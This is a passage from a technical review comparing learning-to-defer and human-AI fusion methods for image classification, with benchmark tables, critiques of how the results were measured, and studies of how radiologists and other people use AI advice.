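Side information therefore helps fusion, although a rejector cannot use it. The theory also suggests asking people a different question from the one the model answers. For example, a hospital with a strong image classifier might gain more from a doctor's judgement of the patient's history than from another reading of the same scan.

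### What happens as models improve

The formula of Steyvers and colleagues shows how quickly the benefit of fusion can shrink. Suppose the person remains 80% accurate on a two-class task, the correlation remains 0.4, and only the model improves:

| Model alone | Fused | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.3% | 4.3 points |
| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.1 points |
| 98.2% | 98.2% | None |

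With a 95% accurate model, fusion prevents about one error per 1,000 human readings, so it would be worthwhile only at a query cost below about 0.001. Even this calculation favors fusion, because it assumes the system receives the person's full scores instead of one label.

The CIFAR-10H results are consistent with this. Compared with the more accurate of the person and the model, fusion reduced error by 0.8 percentage points with ResNet-110, the weakest of the four networks. The reduction was 2.2 points with PreResNet-164, which was almost as accurate as the person, and 1.2 points with DenseNet, which was clearly more accurate than the person.

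All these networks are much weaker than current image models. If a person sees only the same image as a current model, fusing their answers may add little accuracy, and the confusion-matrix rule may even reduce it. People with side information can remain useful for much longer, because reading the image better doesn't give the model facts that are not in it.

### Several people and no clean labels

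The methods so far combine a model with one person or a fixed panel, and most need a known class for each training case. Hospitals often have several readers who disagree and no independent way to settle who is right. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents LECOMH, a system designed for this situation.

Training the system takes three steps. A classifier first learns from the images using methods that tolerate wrong labels. A program called CROWDLAB then combines the readers' labels with this classifier's predictions to estimate a consensus label for each image, and the system discards images on which the consensus is too uncertain. Finally, two more networks learn together from the consensus labels. One uses the image to choose how many people to ask, from none to three. The other computes the final answer from the classifier's output and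 any labels those people gave. The training loss includes a penalty for each person asked.

The table shows accuracy when LECOMH classifies half of the images without human input. The two "simulated" rows use artificial labellers that are wrong about 20% and 50% of the time. Chaoyang is a set of colon tissue images labelled by pathologists, and the last two rows are chest X-ray tasks.

| Images | One person | Model alone | Majority of three people | LECOMH |
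|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 95.1% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated, 20% wrong | 79.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated, 50% wrong | 49.3% | 95.9% | 62.6% | 96.1% |
| Chaoyang | 92.5% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 88.2% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Chest X-rays, nodule or mass | 89.6% | 87.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% |

The medical results are weaker evidence than they look because Zhang and colleagues had no independent diagnoses for these images and used the readers' majority vote as the correct answer. That clearly favours a system that asks the same readers. CIFAR-10H is the fairest test with real people because CIFAR-10 has its own correct labels. On that test, LECOMH beat the model by 1.4 points.

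Much of the medical gain also came from consulting more people. When LECOMH was limited to one person per image, its accuracy fell to 93.0% on Chaoyang and to 91.7% and 92.5% on the two X-ray tasks. Coverage doesn't measure this extra human work, because an image that three people read counts the same as an image that one person read.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced parts of the system with simpler ones. Replacing the learned combiner with a majority vote lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 98.8% to 86.0%, below that of a single person. The consensus labels mattered most when people were often wrong. With simulated labellers who erred half the time, CROWDLAB's consensus was right on 98% of the training images, while a majority vote was right on 69%.

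LECOMH picks people at random and treats them as interchangeable, so it cannot send a case to the best reader or give that reader's label more weight. It also includes the model's output in every final answer. LECODU and CL2DC, for which Zhang and colleagues set a minimum coverage, can also hand a case over to people completely.

### People the system has not met

A confusion matrix estimated from one person may be misleading for another. L2CU, a system by Pitawela and colleagues, instead groups people who make similar mistakes into profiles, based on 20 labels per class from each person during training. One profile might contain people who often confuse horses with deer. Because each person has labelled only a small part of the data, the system generates additional labels with the profile's typical errors. It then trains a separate combiner for each profile.

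A new user first labels a small set of images with known classes, such as 200 images for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The system matches the user to a profile and accepts them only if the classifier is more accurate than they are on these images. An accepted user then labels every image, and the combiner for their profile corrects the labels.

| Images | Users accepted | User's accuracy | After correction |
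|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 80 | 83.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,022 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 182 | 66.2% | 87.8% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 85.8% | 98.8% |

Fusion improved on the accuracy of every accepted user, but the classifier alone was also more accurate than all of them, so the gain over the classifier is more relevant. On CIFAR-10H the classifier alone was right on about 97.1% of images, and fusion gained 2.1 points over it, compared with 5.3 over the user. The fused answer was right 97% of the time when only the classifier was right, and 85% of the time when only the user was right.

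Even the 2.1 points are probably too high for real users. Pitawela and colleagues estimated each person's confusion matrix and drew simulated answers from it, instead of using the person's actual answers to the test images. A simulated user is therefore just as likely to mislabel a clear photograph of a horse as a blurred one, so the simulated errors are independent of the classifier's, given the true class. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4, which indicates that the same images are often hard for both real people and networks.

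It is also unclear how much the profiles contribute. On CIFAR-10N, accuracy was 98.9% with two profiles and 91.8% with a single profile for everyone, but the two groups hardly differed. Their separation score was 0.01, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely distinct ones. Using three, six or ten profiles did not improve the result.

L2CU also does little for the most accurate readers. One Chaoyang pathologist's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3% after L2CU's corrections. The entry test is meant to exclude such people, so a hospital would need another arrangement for them.

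## Comparing handing over and fusing at the same amount of human time

A fusion system that consults a person on every case will often be more accurate than a deferral system that consults a person on a fifth of cases. But the fusion system also receives five times as many human answers, so its higher accuracy does not show that fusing makes better use of them.

Pitawela and colleagues compare deferral and complementing methods on CIFAR-10H. The deferral methods reach accuracies of 81.2% to 97.6%, and the complementing methods reach 98.8% to 99.3%. Their own system uses a human label for every image, but their table does not give the share of images that each deferral method handed over. The 1.7-point difference between the best method of each kind may therefore come from fusing, from extra human labels or from both.

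Accuracy alone can also make a deferral system look better than it is. On images with labels from real annotators, a system trained with one of the deferral losses that Montreuil and colleagues tested reached about 95% accuracy by handing over every image, so its classifier contributed nothing.

### Reading an accuracy-coverage curve

The usual remedy is to plot joint accuracy at each level of coverage. At 100% coverage the model decides every case, so deferral and fusion have the same accuracy if they use the same model. At 0% a person takes part in every case, so a deferral system has the person's accuracy, while a fusion system may do better than the person or the model. Between these two levels, the vertical distance between the curves shows how much accuracy fusing adds when people read the same number of cases.

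The hypothetical batch of 700 easy and 300 hard cases gives these points:

| Coverage | Deferral | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 70% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| 0% | 92.0% | 95.6% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the two curves. The area under each is the method's average accuracy over all levels of coverage, which is 92.2% for deferral and 94.2% for fusion.

The area is convenient for ranking systems, but it can mislead a hospital whose radiologists have time for at most 30% of the cases. Fusion leads by 1.5 points when radiologists read 30% of the cases (70% coverage), and the lead shrinks as they read fewer. Almost nine tenths of the difference in area comes from coverage below 70%, which would require more readings than this hospital's radiologists have time for.

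The left part of the deferral curve is also lower than it needs to be. Accuracy falls from 93.4% to 92.0% because the plot requires the system to hand over easy cases on which the model is better. A real system could leave the spare human time unused and stay at 93.4%, which would raise the area under the curve to 92.7%. It therefore matters whether a point on the curve means exactly that much human time or at most that much.

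*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if all n analysts in a fraud team review every deferred case, the team can review only 1/n as many cases as it could with one analyst on each. When a system may ask several people about one case, the number of human labels is a better measure of effort than coverage. Neither measure accounts for the extra time a hard case may take.

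### Curves from a single trained system

Many published curves come from a system trained only once. In the procedure that Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues describe, a researcher stores the rejector's score for every test case, sorts the cases by score, and hands over the highest-scoring ones until the system reaches the desired coverage. Repeating the last step at other coverage levels produces the whole curve.

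The curve changes with the coverage target used in training, probably because joint training fits the classifier to the cases it is likely to keep. A researcher could therefore train several versions and report only the most favorable curve.

Such a curve is still informative about a hospital that would train one system and adjust the threshold later, but comparing it with a curve made by retraining is unfair. Zhang, Ai and colleagues made this comparison when they tested LECODU in *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (2024). They retrained LECODU with different penalties for using human labels, but drew the curves of single-expert deferral methods by moving a threshold. For the later system CL2DC, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues added the same coverage penalty to every competing method and trained each one for minimum coverages of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

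### LECODU: how many people to ask

With three people available, LECODU uses a selection network to choose one of seven arrangements for each image, based on the image itself. The model can answer alone or together with one, two or three people, or one, two or three people can answer without it. A second network computes the final answer from the classifier's probabilities and the human labels, with zeros replacing any inputs that the chosen arrangement omits. During training, each human label adds a fixed penalty to the loss.

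Some of the arrangements without the model are still a kind of fusion, because the final network combines two or three people's labels. LECODU, like LECOMH, treats people as interchangeable, which Zhang, Ai and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

The plots show accuracy against the number of human labels, up to 10,000 labels for 10,000 images. The deferral curves typically started at the model's accuracy, rose to a peak, and then fell to the accuracy of a single person. When simulated labellers were wrong on 30% or more of the images, deferral was most accurate with no human labels. Fusion systems tended to keep improving as they received more labels. LECODU matched or beat every other method at every number of labels, but its lead over deferral is less certain because some curves came from retraining and others from changing a threshold.

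LECODU's lead over LECOMH, which includes the model's output in every answer, was largest when there were few human labels. With more labels, the two were close. In Pitawela and colleagues' table, LECODU reaches 98.9% on CIFAR-10H and LECOMH reaches 98.8%.

Zhang, Ai and colleagues also tested a version of LECODU that could ask only one person per image. With the same total number of labels, the full system was more accurate on CIFAR-10H, on the Chaoyang colon images and with simulated labellers who were wrong 20% of the time. In these tests, asking several people about a few images improved accuracy more than asking one person about many. The difference was small when labellers were very unreliable. Some of the benefit on Chaoyang is automatic, because the pathologists' majority vote again serves as the correct answer.

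### CL2DC: which person to ask

CL2DC chooses at most one expert for each case, so its coverage directly gives the number of human readings. With two experts, its gate has five options: the model alone, either expert alone, or the model fused with either expert. During training, each option's loss is weighted by the probability the gate gives it. The classifier, gate and fusion network are trained together.

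Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues compared CL2DC with five other systems on seven benchmarks. A-SM and DCE are deferral methods for one expert. Defer-and-Fusion can also combine the expert's answer with the model's. These three learned from labels drawn at random from the available experts, so they could not learn which expert gave each answer. Multi-L2D only defers, but it can choose among experts. The table shows the area under each accuracy-coverage curve, as a percentage.

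| Images | Classes | Experts | A-SM | DCE | Defer-and-Fusion | Multi-L2D | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3 simulated | 76.4 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| Chaoyang | 4 | 2 real | 80.8 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Chaoyang | 4 | 3 real | 82.0 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 2 | 3 real | 87.3 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 91.5 |
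| MiceBone | 3 | 8 real | 80.3 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 2 simulated | 87.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 2 simulated | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.6 |

CL2DC has the largest area throughout, but the table mostly measures the value of choosing the right expert to ask. Multi-L2D cannot fuse, yet it beats Defer-and-Fusion on all seven benchmarks. It also clearly beats LECODU on the X-rays and on Chaoyang with three pathologists, where the experts differ most in accuracy. On MiceBone, where all eight annotators are right on 84% to 86% of the images, LECODU is slightly ahead.

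The effect of fusing is easier to see among the three methods that cannot identify their expert, Defer-and-Fusion, A-SM and DCE. Defer-and-Fusion beats the better of the other two by 0.9 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, MiceBone and both versions of Chaoyang, all of which have at least three classes. On the two-class tasks, it falls behind by 0.4 points on the X-rays and 0.1 on Galaxy Zoo. This is roughly what the theory of bare labels predicts, although Defer-and-Fusion only ties with the better of the other two on HAM10000, which has seven classes. The systems also use different losses, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

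The largest margin, on CIFAR-100, comes in large part from how the experts were simulated. The 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Each simulated expert is always right on six or seven of these groups and wrong half the time on the others, and the three experts together cover all 20. A gate that recognises the group can therefore find an expert who is always right on it, but real specialists seldom divide a field so neatly. In the simulation, accuracy rose considerably when a third expert was added to the first two, but changed little with further experts, up to 50 in all.

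### Removing one option at a time

The most direct test of fusing against handing over comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of CL2DC that could fuse but not defer and another that could defer but not fuse. Both could still let the model decide alone and choose the expert. The areas under the curves were:

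| Images | Fusion only | Deferral only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 92.80 | 92.37 | 93.57 |
| MiceBone | 84.45 | 84.05 | 85.27 |

On Galaxy Zoo, fusion alone was more accurate than deferral alone at high coverage. On MiceBone, deferral alone was more accurate above 60% coverage, but fusion still had the larger area under the curve because it gained more accuracy at lower coverage than it lost at higher coverage. For MiceBone images, a laboratory with time to check only a fifth would therefore find deferral more accurate, while one that could check four fifths would find fusion more accurate.

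These differences are small. MiceBone's test set contains about 1,450 images, so the gap of 0.4 points between fusion and deferral is about six images on average. The areas are means of three runs, reported without a margin of error. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues ran this ablation on only two of their datasets, and one of those used simulated experts.

Fusion's lead on Galaxy Zoo also needs an explanation. The task has two classes and the experts give only labels, so fusion can do no better than follow either the model or the expert. Ideal fusion and ideal deferral should therefore tie when both may use up to the same amount of human time.

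Each simulated expert mislabels 5% of one class and 15% of the other. Suppose the model gives a galaxy a 97% probability of being smooth, and the expert mislabels 5% of smooth galaxies. The expert would be right on only 94.7% of such galaxies, so the model should decide alone. If the gate hands one over by mistake, a deferral system must use the expert's less reliable answer, but a fusion network can keep the model's. Fusion may therefore have done better at high coverage because it corrected some of the gate's mistakes, and a better gate might remove that advantage. At low coverage, no gate can remove fusion's advantage, because the coverage target forces even an ideal deferral system to hand over galaxies that the model classifies more reliably than the expert.

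The full system's behaviour fits this explanation. When both options were available on Galaxy Zoo, its gate selected the expert alone slightly more often than fusion, particularly at high coverage. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also show five example galaxies. The system fused its answer with the chosen expert's label on two of them, and both times the result was the same as the expert's label.

On MiceBone the puzzle is reversed, because fusion does worse than deferral. The dataset has three classes, so fusion can in principle beat deferral, and an ideal fusion rule is never worse because it can always copy the expert. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that at high coverage fusion may bring in a weak expert from a large pool. But a deferral system would have to adopt the same weak expert's answer unchanged, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

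A shortage of training data is another possibility. MiceBone has about 5,800 training images. At 80% coverage, about 1,160 of them involve a person, or roughly 145 for each of the eight annotators if the gate divides them evenly. That may be too few to learn how each annotator's mistakes relate to the model's. Adopting an annotator's answer doesn't require learning this. Galaxy Zoo, by contrast, has 60,000 images in total and only two experts. A data shortage would also explain why the full system did best on both datasets, about 0.8 points above fusion alone, even though an ideal fusion rule would gain nothing from a separate option to defer.

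The X-ray experiment of Pugnana and colleagues is a more recent comparison that also limits the share of cases on which the system may ask for human input. In that experiment, fusion gained only from richer human input. Theory offers little further guidance. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) observes that most formal work on human and AI decisions has analysed deferral, not how to combine the two judgements when both are available.

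### What recorded answers leave out

In the CL2DC tests on Chaoyang, MiceBone and the chest X-rays, the annotators' majority vote also serves as the correct answer. The Chaoyang pathologist's "99% accuracy" therefore means that the other two almost never outvoted this pathologist. This affects the comparison between fusion and deferral less than comparisons with the model alone, because fusion and deferral both consult the annotators.

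The human answers in these tests were recorded in advance or simulated, so no person saw the model's output or knew which images a system would select. This suits both deferral and strict fusion, in which the person answers independently. But annotators who labelled a whole collection may perform differently when they receive only its hardest fifth, and none of these tests accounts for a person tiring as the system sends more cases.

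### PecMan: accuracy across patient groups

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues use PecMan, a system for medical images, to add fairness to the comparison. A model may be less accurate for one group of patients than for another, so the best way to divide the work can differ between groups.

They train PecMan in stages. They first train a shared image network with a loss that gives more weight to difficult cases and to groups on which its performance differs from the overall pattern. They then freeze this network and train a separate final layer for each group, such as men and women. Finally, they train a gate to choose which of these models to use, possibly several at once, and whether to include a clinician. Another network combines the selected answers. The gate's only input is the image, so the hospital doesn't need to supply the patient's sex, age or race when using the system.

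Their benchmark, FairHAI, covers skin images, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. It measures how well a system ranks cases with disease above cases without it, and a second score also penalizes differences between groups. On the area under the curve for this second score, PecMan led LECODU by 1.1 to 2.8 points across the four datasets, and led Fair L2D, a fairness-aware deferral method, by 1.1 to 3.6 points.

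Several features of the benchmark favour fusion. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues reduced every task to two classes, and their simulated clinicians are right on 92% to 98% of cases. The clinicians' errors are random and unrelated to how hard an image is, so the clinician and the model seldom get the same case wrong. The researchers present this as a simplification for controlled testing, not as a model of real clinicians.

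Fusion can also improve the ranking score without changing any yes-or-no decision, so it can beat deferral on this measure even where the two would tie on accuracy. A clinician who answers only yes or no, and is right on 95% of cases in each class, scores 0.95 out of 1. If a model that scores 0.90 by itself, with errors independent of the clinician's, then ranks the cases within the clinician's "yes" group and within the "no" group, the combined score rises to about 0.99. The finer ranking helps if a clinic uses it to decide which patients to see first, but not if the clinic acts only on the yes or no.

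The results also depend heavily on the classifier. FairDi, a method for training a fair model, has no rule for sharing work with people, so Zhang, Masroor and colleagues drew its curve as a straight line from the clinicians' score at 0% coverage to its own score at 100%. For accuracy, a system that handed over cases at random would follow the same line. Yet on the skin images the area under FairDi's curve was 95.9, compared with 94.6 for LECODU, 94.0 for Fair L2D and 97.6 for PecMan.

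PecMan also did better on the skin images than a deferral system built on FairDi. The FairDi system has one model for all patients and cannot fuse, so the test does not separate the benefit of group-specific models from that of fusion. At 50% coverage, PecMan's gate sent about 35% of all cases to the model for the patient's own group and 15% to the model for the other group. Each model worked reasonably well on the other group, which limited the harm from these mismatches.

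### PLACO: several people at different prices

LECODU chooses how many people to ask and CL2DC chooses which one. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses a subset of a team whose members charge different amounts. Earlier work on choosing such subsets assumed that everyone had already labelled every case, in which case choosing a subset saves no money on labels.

PLACO instead predicts each person's label from the model's probabilities and that person's record of mistakes. It scores each person's likely contribution, asks only the selected people for real labels, and fuses these with the model's output by multiplying the evidence, as in the confusion-matrix rule.

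Mallela and colleagues tested PLACO on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H with teams of 5 to 15 simulated people whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%. PLACO was about as accurate as a method that needed everyone to label every image, and it cost much less. A version with a strict budget, equal to 5% of the most the whole team could charge, cost even less but was less accurate. It lost less accuracy with larger teams, which also had larger budgets.

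Only 25% to 35% of the predicted labels were correct, so the selection probably depends more on who is reliable in general than on who suits a particular image. The scoring formula supports this, since the standard version selects anyone who is right on more than 75% of the cases in every class, regardless of the image or what that person charges. It saves money by leaving out unreliable people, and only the version with a budget considers prices.

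PLACO also asks at least one person about every case, so its coverage is always zero. Always asking someone makes sense with the weak models in these tests, which were right on 57% and 43% of the images. With a model that is right on 97%, a hospital would first want to know which cases need no human reading, but PLACO has no option to skip the human.

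## When the person sees the model's answer before deciding

Many systems that aim at joint accuracy use assistance, in which the person sees the model's answer and combines it with their own judgement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments with human-AI systems, and more than 95% of the systems worked this way.

One reason to have a person decide after seeing the model's answer is that the law may prohibit complete automation, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the clinical AI tools approved by the US regulator typically support a clinician instead of acting alone. In interviews for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in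 Healthcare* (2024), doctors discussed software that would check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Some worried that they would stop opening the X-ray if a report was already there, and one worried that a junior colleague would be less confident about disagreeing with the report.

In deferral and in mechanical fusion, the person answers without seeing the model's output, so their past answers show how reliable the next one will be. But a radiologist who first sees the output "opacity, 80%" may report an opacity they would otherwise have dismissed. Their answer then depends on the output, how it is presented and how much they trust it. A fusion rule that combined this answer with the model's output would count the output twice. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, observe that many theoretical models nevertheless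 treat human answers as independent of how the advice is presented.

People can over-rely on the model's advice, accepting it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. The same person can do both on different cases.

### How often assistance beats the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, so −0.23 means the combination did worse by just under a quarter of a standard deviation.

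| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

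Assistance therefore helped people, but on average it did not achieve complementarity. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Researchers build deferral and fusion systems for the same kind of task. Results were better on creation tasks, such as writing or making images, but only 34 results came from these tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

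The combined result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

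The small number of errors left to correct may also contribute. If the AI is right on 95% of cases, a person can correct it on at most 5% and can change a right answer to a wrong one on the other 95%. Models have improved greatly since mid-2023, so more tasks now probably belong in the last row of the table.

The experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any single system. The averages also provide little evidence about combining human and AI judgements by formula, because nearly all the experiments tested assistance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

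### Whether explanations and feedback help

A common proposal is to have the model explain its advice, so that people can spot its mistakes. In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already found a weakness in the earlier evidence for explanations. In the studies they reviewed, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In one study, people detected deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. In face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person, people with AI support likewise did not surpass the AI's accuracy in any of the earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors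 on human–AI teaming*.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. In every condition, people with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence, because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. The gains from accepting correct advice roughly cancelled out the losses from accepting wrong advice.

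Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis. They recoded all 74 papers behind it and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

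| Conditions | Effect with feedback | Effect without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| With AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

These figures again compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI alone. Only the interval for −0.31 clearly excludes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in conditions without explanations, which suggests that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

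The comparison is correlational because none of the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The papers with feedback may therefore differ from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. A crowd worker can learn the right answer immediately, but a radiologist may not learn it for weeks, if ever.

### What radiologists did with AI predictions

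Agarwal and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on how experts use AI advice. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some cases with only the image, some with the AI's probabilities added, some with the patient's clinical history added, and some with both. The history is side information because CheXpert's only input is the image. In two of the experiment's three versions, the radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, and in one of those two, the readings were at least two weeks apart.

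Most of the findings had no definitive test, so the correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but it did not improve their accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower. Clinical history, however, reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the correct answer by 4%.

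The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure alone, and hurt those who would have been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

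log-odds after seeing the AI = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log-odds before seeing the AI)

The odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For someone who reasons correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so b was smaller than d. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

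Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 40%, and the AI's output is twice as common for scans with an opacity as for scans without one. If the output is independent of what the radiologist saw, it should raise the chance to 57%. But if the AI has only detected the faint shadow that the radiologist already saw, the chance should stay at 40%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the output half its weight ends up at about 49%.

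In this example, underweighting the AI limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs. Ignoring the overlap can make assistance harmful, but Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would never do so, because the person would move in the right direction but not far enough.

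### The case for giving each patient to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's output to assign each patient to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the output. They weighed diagnostic errors against the cost of the radiologist's time. Most patients were best assigned to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

This is an argument for deferral in which the system usually hides its prediction from the person who takes the case. But the argument depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they had combined it correctly, assistance would have been the best choice for many more patients.

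The same data also support mechanical fusion. When Agarwal and colleagues used a simple statistical formula to combine the radiologists' unassisted probabilities with the AI's, the result ranked cases better than the AI alone, with a ranking score of 0.88 against 0.85. The formula was apparently fitted to the same cases, which would slightly inflate its score. Radiologists might also report different probabilities if they knew a formula would adjust their answers, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research.

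Another option is to show only confident predictions, since uncertain ones caused the harm here. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this approach reduced the harm from over-reliance overall but increased false negatives.

CheXpert dates from 2019, and the experiment could not show what happens after years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large hospital system across 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called negative but only 84% of those it called positive. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and fewer later. They may have learned when the AI was right or grown used to accepting its findings, and agreement rates alone cannot show which.

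### Why good probabilities are not enough

Combining the two judgements would be difficult even for people who made none of these mistakes. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a task with two classes, where the person and the model both give calibrated probabilities and a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a final answer. They call the rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party.

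A hypothetical set of 16 scans shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Scans | Opacity | Radiologist | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |

The radiologist and the model are both calibrated. For instance, the radiologist gives 15 scans an 80% chance of showing an opacity, and 12 of them do. A rule that averages the two probabilities answers "opacity" every time and is wrong on three scans, as is the radiologist. The model is wrong on one. On 16 more scans, the radiologist and the model swap roles. Over all 32, the radiologist and the model are each wrong on four, but the averaging rule is wrong on six. Following whichever is more confident gives the same six errors.

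The proof generalises this construction to any rule that sometimes overrules the person and sometimes overrules the model. It combines a set of cases where overruling the person is a mistake with a set where overruling the model is a mistake. Calibration does not rule out such cases, because it describes each party's probabilities separately. In the example, the radiologist's estimate is accurate on average across the scans rated 80%, but none of those the model puts at 25% shows an opacity.

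A rule trained on past pairs of probabilities could learn this and get all 32 scans right. So the theorem does not apply to rejectors and fusion rules that learn from records of how the person and the model perform together. Peng and colleagues name independent errors as another condition that can make combining work, though nobody can guarantee that a person's errors will be independent of a model's. The theorem is most relevant to assistance, where someone sees a probability and has no record of when it is more reliable than their own. The lack of such a record may be one reason feedback could help.

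It is also a worst-case result, showing that every substantive rule fails somewhere but not how often. It covers only yes-or-no accuracy, and Peng and colleagues leave open the case of tasks with more than two classes. Their one exception is a rule in which one party makes every decision unless the other is completely certain and overrides it. With calibrated probabilities, even 95% confidence is not enough to make overriding safe.

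### Why the most accurate model may be the wrong one to show

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues ask which model a developer should train, given how people will use its advice. In their set-up, the person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case themselves. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving costs λ in time and effort. If the person is right with probability a, they should accept when the model's confidence is at least

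a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person always solves cases correctly, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Suppose one calibrated model is 98% sure on half the cases and 72% sure on the rest, so it is right 85% of the time. The person accepts its answers on the first half and solves the rest, for an average utility of 0.73. A second model is 98% sure on 70% of cases and guesses on the others. It is right 83.6% of the time, but the average utility rises to 0.82 because the person has to solve fewer cases.

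The model's accuracy matters only on cases where people will rely on it. Wilder and colleagues trained models to do well on cases that people find hard, whereas this approach improves the model on cases where people will accept its advice. The person, rather than the system, also decides when to hand over a decision.

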